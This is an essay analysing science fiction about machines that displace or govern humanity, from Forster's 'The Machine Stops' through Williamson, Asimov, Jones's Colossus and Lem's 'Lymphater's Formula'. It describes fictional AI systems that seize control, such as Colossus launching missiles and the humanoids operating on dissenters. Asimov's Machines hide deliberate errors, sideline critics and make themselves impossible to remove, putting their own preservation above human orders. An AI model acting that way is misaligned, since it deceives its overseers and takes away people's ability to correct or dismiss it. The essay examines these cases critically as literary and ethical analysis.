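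In Hamilton's story, Detmold's diary doesn't explain why the brain attacks a town, and records only his fear that a metal horde will sweep over the Earth. Nobody has enslaved or mistreated the brain, and Hamilton describes it as untroubled by love, hate or fear. It can hardly be short of metal, since it can get that from soil. It might want to destroy people before they destroy it, but then it must at least want to survive. The best explanation may be that Hamilton gave it the role of the Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, nearly all of Hamilton's early stories follow a formula taken from that novel, in which an unearthly power rises up to threaten the world.

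Hamilton's story therefore does not show that cold intelligence leads to war. A machine that feels nothing has no reason to hate us, or to spare us if we get in its way. Dneprov's crabs kill Cookling for the metal in his teeth. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) takes power to do the job people gave it, and Lem's machine in "Lymphater's Formula" is neither a servant nor an enemy.

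These cases call for different precautions. Helena hoped to prevent hatred by treating the robots well and making them more like us. Better treatment might remove a grievance, but it would have made no difference to the crabs.

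## Machines that serve or govern until people have nothing to do

Machines can also make people redundant without grievance or fighting, by doing what people want and doing it well. Between 1909 and 1966, six writers imagined this happening as people came to depend on machines or live under their guardianship. They disagreed about whether the result was a disaster.

### Forster's Machine

The people in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) live alone in underground rooms like the cells of a beehive. Each room has a self-moving armchair and buttons for food, music, baths, clothes and literature. Vashti knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one. She gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music over a kind of videophone. When her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him, she replies that she can already see him.

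People in this world have stopped walking, touching one another, bringing up their children and looking at things for themselves. A fashionable lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends tenth-hand ones. Their bodies have changed too. Vashti has no teeth or hair, and a passenger who drops a book on the way to an airship feels the muscles of his arm instead of picking it up.

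Most dangerously, nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. The people who did left full instructions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a part. They tend it with what Forster calls "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", which works until something breaks that nobody knows how to mend. Sighing sounds interrupt the music, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain to one committee, which promises to forward the complaints to another, and after a while they get used to the faults. Then the beds stop arriving. The committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Eventually the light and air fail, and the people underground die.

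Forster's Machine still needs people to mend it, so they are not strictly redundant, but they can't do the job. Butler had argued in *Erewhon* that most people would die within weeks if they lost their machines, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. Forster adds that people might lose their machines because those who rely on a machine for everything get no practice at repairing it.

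Kuno reverses some of the damage. He relearns what "near" and "far" mean by walking up and down the platform outside his room until he is tired. He strengthens his arms by holding out a pillow, then climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface. He meets people there, though Vashti believes no higher form of life survives on the surface, and he dies expecting those people to carry on.

Kuno's society works against any recovery of physical strength. It kills babies who look likely to grow strong, on the grounds that they would be unhappy, and refuses his request to become a father. If this went on long enough, people would inherit their weakness, and exercise alone would no longer cure it.

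### Machines that never break down

In Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), the machines work perfectly and people decline anyway. An experiment throws a scientist from the year 3059 seven million years into the future. On the way home he overshoots and lands in 1932, where he tells his story to a man who gives him a lift. He describes cities that people had abandoned perhaps 300,000 years before his visit. Repair machines still move about the streets, a restaurant serves him a good meal, and freight ships still arrive from Venus and Mars, because nobody has ever ordered the machines to stop.

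The few remaining people are gentle, have large heads and can live for 3,000 years. One of them does extremely hard calculus in his head, but only because the traveller asks him to. They have lost their curiosity. They wonder about the machines and the stars but never try to find anything out, and the traveller learns more in six months than they have in two or three thousand years. They cannot read, and their language has changed so much that they can't understand their ancestors' recordings. Long ago somebody switched off the machines that could think, and nobody knows how to switch them on again.

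They are also dying out. One city of 100,000 people has only about one birth a month. Even if every child lived the full 3,000 years, that rate would sustain a population of only 36,000 (12 × 3,000).

It is less clear that the machines are to blame. The traveller describes humanity as a race in its old age, but species don't grow old as individuals do, so this explains very little. Dependence on the machines better explains the ignorance. If food arrives whether or not anyone knows where it comes from, people have little reason to learn this or teach it to their children. But plenty of people with comfortable lives enjoy learning for its own sake, and Campbell gives no good reason why they should all have stopped.

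The traveller deciphers some old records, restarts five of the thinking machines, connects them and orders them to build "a curious machine", rather than trying to cure the people. If they succeed, a machine will ask questions on Earth again, taking the place of the humans who had come to depend on machines.

Campbell tried a different ending in "The Machine" (1935), one of three linked stories that the blogger mporcius (2021) found in old magazines. A human-like race on the planet Dwranl builds a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself. The machine that eventually results meets everyone's needs. The people become less intelligent and less civil, forget how to look after themselves and start to treat the machine as a god. It concludes that its help is harming them and leaves so that they must learn to live without it.

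The machine evidently thinks that people can recover their abilities if it leaves, but leaving is harsh because people who have forgotten how to grow food still need to eat while they learn. In the sequels, alien invaders enslave the people it left behind, whose descendants eventually rebel.

Forster's people also worship their Machine, but it never shows any sign of considering what is good for them. Campbell's machine does consider this, and it acts on its judgement without asking anyone. That makes it a guardian, although an unusual one, because it decides that people would be better off without one.

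### Economic redundancy in *Player Piano*

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is much closer to the world its readers knew. Vonnegut had worked in public relations for General Electric, which was learning to run machine tools automatically. In the novel, American managers and engineers keep the factories going without workers during a third world war, and afterwards they see no reason to hire the workers back. Machines repeat the recorded movements of the best machinists. A huge computer called EPICAC calculates how much of everything the country should make. People still elect a president, but he has no say in its calculations.

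Managers, engineers and a few others still have proper jobs. Most other men must choose between the army and a public works corps that does work such as mending roads. They have houses, kitchen appliances and insurance, and unlike the people in Forster's and Campbell's stories, they have lost very little ability. When Paul Proteus, a factory manager, has car trouble in the poorer part of town, a man from the works corps, a good mechanic who can't get a job as one, repairs the fuel pump with a gasket cut from the sweatband of his hat.

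This is economic redundancy, which means that nobody needs to buy a person's labour. It need not remove all purpose from life, because people have always found purpose in unpaid activities such as bringing up children, practising a religion or growing vegetables. One of Vonnegut's characters washes clothes by hand after her washing machine breaks, and says that it gives her something to do. Her problem is the lack of a task, and has little to do with wages.

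The men in the works corps have tasks, but they suspect that the government employs them mainly to keep them busy. They want work that would matter if they left it undone. A wage used to be fairly good evidence that work mattered, since employers seldom pay for work they don't need. This is why economic redundancy is so demoralising in the novel, even though nobody goes hungry.

Proteus repeats Wiener's argument about the two industrial revolutions and credits him. Proteus suspects that machines have already gone further and begun to devalue thinking itself. Engineers can be replaced too, and one of them, Bud Calhoun, loses his job soon after designing a device that does it.

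Near the end, the townspeople smash machines almost indiscriminately in an uprising. Soon afterwards, some of them are happily repairing a drinks machine at the railway station, although hardly anyone likes the orange drink it sells. They still have the skills to take back their work easily, but they could lose it again just as easily because they enjoy building the sort of machines that replaced them.

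### How an order to protect removes every freedom

The characters in *Player Piano* could in principle decide to use fewer machines, but the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" would not allow it. The story appeared in July 1947 in *Astounding Science Fiction*, which Campbell was by then editing.

Underhill sells big, clumsy household robots that splash the soup. Walking home one day, he finds a new shop selling small, graceful black machines called humanoids, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Although it contains no reference to power, the humanoids can use it to justify complete control in a few steps.

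1. **Work.** It tires people, and the humanoids do it better. Their brochure shows a woman wearily typing, then lying on a beach while a humanoid types for her. After a free trial, one of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more.
2. **Property.** The humanoids see no further need for human businesses, so they ask Underhill to sign over everything he owns in return for their service. When he refuses, one of them tells him, "You have no choice, really." Nobody threatens him. The humanoids make a large deposit at his bank, the bank refuses to lend him any more, and a customer asks for her money back.
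3. **Movement.** Driving causes accidents. Underhill drives into cross traffic, and a humanoid that is helping the police tells him that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that there will be no need for police once every human being is "completely supervised".
4. **Home life.** Kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces, so Underhill's wife may not cook. As William H. Stoddard's essay *Perfect Servants* (2006) points out, she may not read novels either, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.
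5. **Thought.** Someone who resents all this is unhappy, and the humanoids count unhappiness as a harm. They treat it by operating on the brain.

The order to obey doesn't prevent this, because the humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them, and almost everything people want to do carries some risk. The Kirkus review of a later edition of *The Humanoids* describes a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden.

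Two changes to the Prime Directive might have stopped most of it: a minimum level of risk, below which the humanoids must leave people alone, and an exception for risks that people choose to take. Neither would be easy to write, because somebody would have to decide how likely a burn must be before a humanoid may take away the frying pan, and whether Underhill's ten-year-old son can choose for himself to play football in the street.

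The Underhills' lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His earlier discoveries had led to a terrible war, so he built machines to protect people from themselves and made sure nobody could tamper with the machines' orders. He and Underhill build a device to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it fails. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, Sledge is healthier after his stay in hospital, and the humanoids say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. Underhill assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. He sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

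Lem later wrote the "Twenty-fourth Voyage" of his space traveller Ijon Tichy, in which a machine carries out a vague order too thoroughly, and *Return from the Stars*, which features a medical cure for aggression.

### The Three Laws and the good of humanity

Isaac Asimov's robots follow very similar orders. He set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase, they are:

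1. A robot must not injure anyone, or let anyone come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must do what people tell it, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must keep itself in existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Most of Asimov's robots deal with only a few people at a time, so they can apply the First Law to each of them. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four enormous computers called the Machines plan Earth's entire economy. Mathematicians designed a robot brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated this about ten times, until no human could check the result. Famine and war are over. The official in charge of the Eastern Region, which has 1.7 billion people, cheerfully calls his job largely a sinecure.

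Then small things go wrong. There is too much steel, and a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant because the Machine did not warn him that a more efficient one was about to open in the same city. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks a Machine about the steel and gets the reply, "The matter admits of no explanation." He suspects that the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, is feeding them false information.

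Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, works out that a Machine planning for millions of people can't apply the First Law to each of them separately. If it allows the new iodine plant, Vrasayana loses his business, but if it prevents the plant, iodine costs more and some people may go short. The First Law also covers harm through inaction, so the Machine can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. It has to compare the harm on each side, and Calvin restates its rule as "No Machine may harm humanity", by action or inaction. Asimov later made this a separate law for the robots, numbered zero because it takes priority over the other three.

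The change allows the Machine to do a little harm to one person in order to prevent greater harm to everyone. The Machines also expect humanity to suffer without them, so they protect humanity partly by protecting themselves. This gives self-preservation, the lowest of the Three Laws, the force of the highest. Human orders can't override it, because the duty to obey always gave way to the duty to prevent harm.

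The errors are therefore deliberate. According to COVE's educational website entry *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, the Machines cause the disturbances to remove threats such as members of the Society. They do it gently, and Vrasayana still finds work as an engineer in the rival plant, though with lower pay and less responsibility. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the Machines as making human conflicts avoidable "while making themselves indispensable".

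Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that humanity never had a say, because economic forces, the weather and the fortunes of war always determined its future. She thinks the Machines hide what they are doing to avoid hurting people's pride.

Calvin's reply is only partly right. Nobody in 1950 controlled the world economy, but voters could dismiss a government that had managed their part of it badly. The Machines take away that power because, unlike a drought that ruins a farmer, they find their critics and move them to less influential jobs.

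### A guardian with missiles

Asimov's Machines need to do only a little harm because their opponents are weak, but the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) kills people. The American government gives Colossus, which is sealed inside a mountain, control of its nuclear missiles because a computer will not panic or lose its temper. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, has made sure that no enemy can switch it off, so he can't switch it off either.

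Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles to make them restore it. Together the computers take command of the world. Colossus promises to end war and to solve problems such as famine and disease. It expects people to come to love it, but Forbin says they never will.

The builders of Colossus wanted it to prevent war, and one sure way to do that is to make certain that nobody else can start one, so its behavior is not a simple malfunction. They had also given it all the power it needed, so it only has to make threats, while the humanoids have to take over a town house by house.

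Colossus is a difficult case for anyone who accepts Calvin's way of comparing harms. Suppose a computer could kill 10,000 people to prevent a nuclear war that would kill 200 million. If only the totals matter, the computer should do it, and should keep ruling afterwards if that keeps the risk low. Readers who accept what happens to Vrasayana but reject this need some limit on what a guardian may do to one person, however good the total. The First Law set such a limit before the Machines reinterpreted it.

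### Why Williamson and Asimov disagree

Stoddard finds that Asimov's robots and Williamson's humanoids follow the same basic rules. The humanoids' Prime Directive doesn't include self-preservation, but they have to survive in order to serve. Stoddard attributes the two writers' opposite verdicts on the machines to politics. In the first half of the twentieth century, governments came to play a much larger part in daily life, and people disagreed about whether government agencies served the public or threatened freedom. On this reading, Asimov's Machines make a planned economy work despite powerful executives who would rather decide for themselves, and the humanoids take over all production, as classical socialists wanted the state to do.

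In a later appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard presents Williamson's story as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. Many of Asimov's robot stories were already in print when Williamson's appeared, but "The Evitable Conflict" came out three years later, so Williamson's story can't be a reply to it.

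Politics may explain why the two writers took different sides on whether losing the power to choose is a harm in itself. Williamson assumes that it is, and his humanoids go wrong because they protect people from every other harm. Campbell's magazine printed the point under the title: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" Calvin assumes that the loss is harmless as long as people are well off and don't notice it. Her view is easier to accept because the Machines take much less. The humanoids don't let Underhill's wife make dinner, while people under the Machines still work, argue and follow fashions in flavoured yeast.

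Consent doesn't settle the matter. The humanoids expect most people to sign after a free trial, and they tell Underhill openly what they plan to do. Asimov's Machines are less honest, and although people agreed to let them plan production, nobody agreed to let them decide who should have influence. By this standard Asimov's world is worse, although he presents it as the better one. Agreement in Two Rivers, Underhill's town, also means little, because the alternative is bankruptcy and the humanoids can produce agreement by surgery.

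Williamson's sequel novel, *The Humanoids*, raises the same problem. Kirkus Reviews finds it more hopeful than the original story. Stoddard says the ending can be read as favourable to the humanoids, but is unsure whether Williamson meant it seriously or as grim irony. When a machine can change people's minds directly, their praise for it is poor evidence that it treats them well.

Both arrangements are also very hard to reverse. Sledge made the humanoids impossible to tamper with. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines quietly weaken anyone who tries to get rid of them. The official in charge of the Tropic Region insists that people could manage without his Machine, though more slowly and less well, and he may be right about digging canals.

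One story turns out better for people than the other, but only because each author decided what the outcome would be. If the humanoids operated on everyone, people would all be safe, healthy and content. The humanoids would have succeeded if nothing else mattered. Most readers would still object that the patients no longer choose anything, which is what Williamson and Calvin disagree about. We can't settle that disagreement by comparing outcomes until we decide whether choice is part of a good outcome.

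Calvin admits that she doesn't know what would be best for humanity. She thinks it might be a simpler farming life with fewer people, but that only the Machines can know. If they are wrong, nobody could tell. This is the best reason to care about reversibility. People who can dismiss a guardian don't have to settle in advance exactly what counts as harm, because they can try its rule and change their minds. Neither Underhill nor Byerley can do this, so reversibility doesn't separate the two stories.

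## Lem's "Lymphater's Formula": a machine that has no use for us

The humanoids and Asimov's Machines take control because they are built to protect people. The machine in "Lymphater's Formula" has no interest in protecting anyone. Its inventor destroys it on its first night, which neither Underhill nor Byerley could do to the machines in their stories. Years later, the inventor is still frightened because he believes he has only delayed its arrival.

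Lem tells the story as one long speech by Ammon Lymphater, a shabby man of sixty, to a stranger whose words we never hear. Lymphater has followed the stranger from a bookshop because he saw him buy two scientific journals that Lymphater can't afford. He asks to look through them, finds nothing, and says he now has another two weeks of peace. The stranger, a mathematician of about thirty, buys him a coffee. Lymphater warns that he has told his story several times and has always held back the details that would let anyone check it.

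### An elephant, as an ant describes it

Lymphater begins his story in the 1970s, which was the future for Lem's first readers. He was a young university assistant who read everything about cybernetics and found that the theories didn't fit together. He decided to start again as though Wiener had never lived, and spent two years studying nervous systems, beginning with mussels. When he reached the human brain he wanted to laugh, because anatomists had given poetic names to parts whose purpose they didn't know.

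Everyone who wanted to build a thinking machine took the human brain as the model and assumed that a machine could rival it only by resembling it. Lymphater compares them to an ant that has never seen an elephant and, when asked what one is, answers that it is a very, very big ant.

Lymphater most dislikes the human brain's need to learn. He thinks it is a handicap, though people usually count it as our great strength, since a newborn child knows nothing and can learn almost anything. He complains that we study for half our lives and then find that three-quarters of it was useless, while an ant hatches knowing nearly all it needs. If people inherited knowledge, he says, a descendant of Leonardo da Vinci would make Newton look like an idiot.

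The inheritance of acquired characteristics was a touchy subject in Lem's Poland. The Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko taught that living things pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, and the SF Encyclopedia records that the state's adulation of his theories got Lem into trouble. Lymphater wishes people inherited what their parents learned, but he doesn't claim that they do.

He thinks insects might have become our superiors if they had been able to breathe better. Air reaches their tissues through fine tubes that work well only over short distances, so insects and their brains stay small. Evolution can only repeat, adjust and add to what is already there, whereas an engineer who found such a fault would start again with a new design.

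Lymphater first thought of building an electronic ant brain, then saw no reason to copy evolution's mistakes. He asked instead whether ants ever do anything they have neither inherited nor learned.

### Between two and four ants

He took this question to Shentarl, a famous ant specialist who was dying of leukaemia. Shentarl told him about *Acanthis rubra willinsoniana*, a red ant (Lem's invention) from the Amazon forest. A biologist called Willinson had been carrying live specimens when his jeep fell into a crevice and scattered them over a stony plateau. The ants immediately began hiding in cracks to catch the only prey there, as if they had always lived among rocks. Another specialist, Loreto, had suggested that their ancestors came from the mountains, but Shentarl called him a fool.

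Lymphater wrote to Willinson, who replied that in a nest of about a thousand ants, only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent had built traps. The theory therefore starts from the behaviour of two to four ants, although Willinson says he repeated the experiment twice with the same result. The ants had built the traps in heat of up to 50 degrees. When the plateau cooled to 14, they almost stopped.

Lymphater then read reports of telepathy. He dismissed 95 per cent as hysteria and fraud and called another 4 per cent uncertain, but he kept the last 1 per cent because it was roughly as rare as the trap-building. He thought migrating birds confirmed the link with heat, because they have a body temperature of about 40 degrees and can find their way under a starless sky.

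Lymphater concluded that a chemical reaction in living tissue can give an animal knowledge of the world without its senses. The reaction works best just past the point where protein sets, as egg white does in a pan, and by then the animal is dead. He thinks the dinosaurs developed this reaction too far and died out. The red ant survives because its body chemistry limits the reaction.

Because a designer doesn't have to keep his creation alive, Lymphater could draw up a system of gels that would have to die biologically before it could think. The mathematics allowed only two versions, and he chose the simpler one. Nobody would pay for it. Van Gaelis, who had won a Nobel Prize for a machine with the reactions of a fourteen-month-old child, listened to him for almost three hours but refused to help. Lymphater had lost his university post and begun to drink when a relative he hardly knew left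 him a plantation in Brazil, which sold for a million.

### The night the machine ran

Lymphater's machine filled his laboratory, and he had to put about 28,000 components in the attic. He followed his formula without knowing why each part had to go where it did. He compares this to someone who knows no geometry joining three equal rods end to end and getting an equilateral triangle without planning to.

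Lymphater took Benzedrine, an amphetamine, to stay awake. On the last night he heated the machine for three hours until the clear solution turned white and set. Then a voice said "At last" through an old loudspeaker that wasn't connected to the machine.

Lymphater calls the machine "He". It has no sensors, but it reads his mind. It tells him that its knowledge has been spreading through space at the speed of light since it started. It knew the Sun after eight minutes, and it will know the whole solar system after four hours and Alpha Centauri after four years. It already knows everything about people. It says that all life from the trilobites onwards was its embryo, and that people were part of this but are now dispensable. It promises not to hurt them because it does not want to become a parricide.

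The machine goes on to speak of "the desperate efforts of his midwife, evolution", in Antonia Lloyd-Jones's English translation, quoted in Asymptote's *Irreconcilable Truths of Our Evolution* (2021). Evolution could not produce the machine directly, so it first had to produce rational creatures who could.

Until then Lymphater had thought of the machine as another mechanical brain, though an extremely clever one. He now saw that it would not serve people, any more than people would devote their science and culture to helping eels. It would not fight people either. But it had the answer to every question they could ask, so inventors, philosophers and teachers would have nothing left to do.

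He also thought about the second version, which would be almost seven times as complicated. It might know the whole universe at once, without waiting for light to cross it, and surpass the first machine by as much as the first had surpassed us.

Lymphater decided to destroy the machine that same night. It knew as soon as the idea formed in his mind and did not try to stop him. It told him calmly that a delay of two hundred or a thousand years made no difference to it. Others would find the formula, and if they destroyed their machines too, somebody else would build another. He poured acid over the gels, crushed them, and ran out at dawn with burnt and bleeding hands. People now think he wrecked a machine that had never worked, and he wishes they were right, because then he could die in peace.

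### A missing space traveller

When the Warsaw publisher Iskry printed "Lymphater's Formula" in 1961, it listed the story in the table of contents under "From the memoirs of Ijon Tichy". Tichy is Lem's comic space traveller, who meets a series of strange inventors in these "memoirs". But his name doesn't appear in the story, and later editions left the heading out.

Krywak doubts that the heading was an editor's mistake, because Lem supervised the printing of his books. He thinks Lem probably wrote the story for the Tichy series, perhaps to close it, and later decided that it didn't belong there. Tichy normally narrates the stories and sees each invention himself, but here the inventor narrates and the invention no longer exists. The silent listener specializes in a difficult branch of geometry, an unlikely job for Tichy, who is always in space. The inventors in the Tichy stories are grotesque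 and usually have low motives, whereas Lymphater is dignified and motivated mostly by curiosity. Krywak's explanation is plausible, but he infers it only from the stories.

### The argument for despair

Lymphater's fear depends on four premises.

1. Evolution cannot reach some kinds of mind.
2. Some of those minds are possible, and are better than ours.
3. A mind that evolved can build them.
4. What can be built will be built.

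The machine concludes that humans were a means of producing it and that destroying one machine only delays the next. Butler had also predicted that machines would take our place, but he described them improving gradually, whereas Lymphater's machine has to arrive in a single step.

### Half a wheel

Lymphater uses the wheel to explain the jump. A leg or a fin can evolve into a wing because it is useful for something else while it changes. He thinks evolution could never make a wheel, because half a wheel is useless.

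Suppose that turning a leg into a wheel takes three successive changes, and that each animal raises the following average number of young in a population that otherwise stays the same size.

| Design | Young raised per parent |
|---|---|
| Leg | 1.0 |
| Leg with a stub of an axle | 0.9 |
| Leg with an axle and part of a rim | 0.8 |
| Working wheel | 1.5 |

If 1,000 animals have the stub, 900 will have it in the next generation, 810 in the one after, and about five after fifty generations. A working wheel would spread fast, but animals with a partly formed one keep dying out before it can evolve. An engineer doesn't have this problem, because no animal has to survive with the half-built wheel.

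"Cannot" is too strong, though. Suppose 10,000 animals are born in each generation and each change happens once in 100,000 births. A new animal with a stub then appears about every ten generations, and its line runs to about ten animals before dying out, so there is on average one stub per generation. If the stub were the only bad step, a wheel would appear about once in 100,000 generations, which is not long in the history of life. The second bad step raises the wait to about two billion generations. The wait therefore depends heavily on the number of bad steps and the size of the population.

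The wheel turned out to be a poor example of something evolution could not produce. In the 1970s, biologists showed that many bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail with a tiny rotary motor. Lymphater's gels are a better example, because the machine works only when it is biologically dead, and dead animals cannot reproduce.

The first premise is therefore reasonable in a weaker form: natural selection is very unlikely to reach some designs an engineer could build. This does not show that any of those designs is a mind.

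### Knowledge from nowhere

The second premise is in more trouble, because the superior mind in the story knows things that it has not inherited, learned or sensed. Shannon's theory gives a way to say what is wrong with this. The information that a machine carries about some fact is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where X is the fact, M is the state of the machine, H(X) is the uncertainty about the fact, and H(X | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's state. If the fact is which of thirty-two cards is on a table next door, H(X) is five bits. If nothing connects the card to the machine, examining the machine doesn't help, all five bits of uncertainty remain, and I is zero. However clever the machine is, it will name the right card one time in thirty-two. Intelligence can get more out of evidence, but there has to be some evidence.

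The same rule applies to inherited knowledge. Ants that hid in the right places had young while the others starved, and over many generations this left information about the world in the ants' bodies. Reasoning alone can also produce some knowledge. A mind in a sealed box could work out that there is no largest prime number, but not that Jupiter has moons.

Even the ants on the plateau are less mysterious than Shentarl thinks. They could feel the rock and smell their prey. A simple inherited habit of waiting in gaps would work as well among stones as among tree roots, even if no ancestor had ever seen a mountain. Lymphater suggests something close to this when he wonders whether the ant quickly builds a model of its new surroundings, though it would have to perceive them first.

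The story's timing is wrong even if the machine has a sense that physics has not yet discovered, and the expanding sphere is how that sense works. The machine takes eight minutes to learn about the Sun, which is about how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. If it only receives what the Sun gives off, it should know about the Sun immediately, as we do when we look up, because light that left the Sun eight minutes ago is always arriving. If it sends out a signal and waits for it to come back, it needs more than sixteen minutes.

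Lymphater also says that his machine met the conditions of Alan Turing's universal machine, an imaginary device that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Turing described the device in a 1936 paper, where he also proved that it cannot answer every question. For example, it has no general method for telling whether a given program will ever finish. If Lymphater's machine was only a universal machine, it could not answer every question either.

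Better minds may still be possible without any of this. A machine with ordinary cameras and microphones that thought a million times faster than a person would break no rule of information theory, and it could make philosophers just as redundant. But the first premise would then need a new defence, since Lymphater's lethal chemistry would no longer explain why evolution had not produced such a mind. The difference in materials might explain it. Our fastest nerves carry signals at a little over a hundred metres a second, while a metal wire carries them at a large fraction of the speed of light, and it is hard to see how an animal could evolve wires from nerves by small, useful steps.

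### Does "can" mean "will"?

People have built things that evolution never produced, such as radios, so the third premise is at least plausible. The triangle supports the premise by suggesting that someone could build a superior mind without understanding it. But the builder would still need the formula, and a design can exist without anyone ever finding it.

Nobody in the story argues for the fourth premise. Lymphater comes closest when he says that he reached his formula by following clues that anyone else could follow. He forgets that he also needed luck, which came as a jeep accident, a dying expert who no longer believed what his own monograph said about ants, and a million from a man he barely knew.

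The Catalan writer Josep Conill, in *El cibernètic en el laberint*, agrees with the machine that destroying it is futile. Writing about another of Lem's inventors, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture therefore supports the machine's claim only if that effort continues. Conill sees no sign that it will stop, and quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who said our civilisation treats whatever can be done as something that must be done. But Anders was criticising an attitude, which could change.

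If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody rebuilds the machine, the chance that nobody has done so is 76 per cent after 27 years, 13 per cent after 200 years, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 years. This is why the machine can be calm. But if people understood the danger and halved the yearly risk every century, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that nobody ever rebuilt it. The claim that the machine is inevitable therefore depends on a prediction about how people will behave for as long as they exist.

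Lymphater does little to reduce the risk. He tells a trained mathematician about the ant, the heat and the gels that have to set, and says that exactly two solutions exist. He says he could explain it all with two equations on a napkin. He doesn't write them down, but his main safeguard is that nobody believes him.

### The story without a purpose in nature

Lymphater calls evolution a blind sculptor, but the machine calls it a midwife making desperate efforts, which a blind process can't do. Asymptote points out that when Lymphater is most excited, he says "evolution" where another man would say "God".

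Paul Di Filippo (2021), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Stanisław Lem’s The Truth and Other Stories*, compares the story to Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God", in which monks use a computer to finish listing all the names of God, and the stars start to go out because humanity has done what it was made for. Clarke's story has a God who could have intended this, but natural selection has no purpose, and Di Filippo himself writes of evolution's "blind drives".

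Much of the argument holds without the idea of purpose. Selection produced an animal that can design things, a designer can make things that selection probably wouldn't, and one of those things might surpass its designer. But it no longer follows that humans were a means to anything. A woman's grandchildren could not have existed without her, but they were not necessarily the point of her life, and she would not have failed if she had never had any. The machine is related to humanity in the same way, and has no special right to inherit the Earth.

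The machine also has less reason to be confident that it will return. It tells Lymphater that a higher species, once it has appeared, can never disappear, but biology has no such rule, and the machine disappears a few minutes later. It may be right that somebody will build another machine like it, but that depends on people.

### A genius or an escaped patient

Krywak points out that Lymphater could be either a tragic genius or a man who has escaped from an asylum, and that Lem leaves the reader to decide.

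There are good reasons to doubt Lymphater's account. He had been taking amphetamines to stay awake when he heard a voice from a loudspeaker that wasn't connected to the machine. Amphetamines and lack of sleep can each make people hear voices. The voice told him that the whole history of life had been leading up to his experiment. No one else heard it, and he destroyed the evidence himself. His dates are also inconsistent, at least in the Spanish translation, where he says the work began less than thirty years ago, took eleven years, and ended exactly twenty-seven years ago. That may be a mistake by Lem or the translator.

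*The Truth* (Lem, 1964) has a similar narrator, a physicist writing in a locked room with no handle on the door. His doctors say he has delusions about fire. He says he and two colleagues filmed something like living cells in a superheated gas. They showed parts of the film to two biologists without telling them what it was, and both took it for ordinary microscopic life. We have only the physicist's word for this, but he does describe a test that might have proved him wrong. Lymphater describes no such test for his machine, though he could simply have asked it for a fact he didn't know and checked the answer later.

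If Lymphater is mad, the machine never spoke, but the four premises are no weaker, because a fictional machine that works is not evidence that a real one could. His madness would matter more to his own life, since he would have spent it trying to protect the world from what was only noise from a loudspeaker.

### "Lymphater's syndrome"

If Lymphater is sane, he has done something he regards as both a triumph and a crime. Krywak calls this conflict between reason and ethics "Lymphater's syndrome". By building the machine, Lymphater went along with nature and harmed humanity. By destroying it, he protected humanity, but Krywak thinks that from outside this looks like a childish rebellion that only postpones an outcome already decided.

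Krywak contrasts Lymphater with the inventors Tichy meets. They copy what nature has already made, and since nothing forces them to, we can blame them for the results. Lymphater makes something new, which Krywak considers nature's next goal. He concludes that we should pity Lymphater and not judge him, because his act was necessary and therefore beyond moral judgement. Krywak sets this view against existentialism, which was fashionable in Poland when Lem wrote the story and which held that people are completely free and therefore completely responsible.

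This reading has two problems. Krywak says that good and evil don't apply to nature, so it is hard to see how going along with nature could be good. And even if somebody was bound to build the machine one day, Lymphater did not have to, and he is still responsible for building it, just as a murderer is responsible for killing someone who would have died one day anyway.

The conflict can arise between human values alone, though. Lymphater spent eleven years and all his money trying to learn how a mind could know the world, then poured acid over the machine, the only thing that could have told him. He cared about knowledge and about people having a part in finding it, and that night he could not satisfy both.

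### A machine that doesn't care

Lymphater says there was no possibility of the sort of conflict with the machine that people once imagined to frighten their children. He describes it as indifferent to people, unlike Radius in *R.U.R.*, who wants to rule over them.

An indifferent machine could still be dangerous. Lymphater thinks that if people got in its way, the machine would treat them as we treat animals that annoy us. He asks whether we hate caterpillars, wolves or mosquitoes. We mostly don't, but we kill them. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat kills the frogs without having anything against them. How an indifferent machine treats people depends on whether it needs anything they need. Lymphater's machine seems to need very little, since it sits in its containers and learns.

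Di Filippo connects Lem's work with that of H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer, in whose stories humanity is insignificant in an indifferent universe. But Lovecraft's universe existed before people did, whereas Lymphater built his machine, and it is willing to talk to him.

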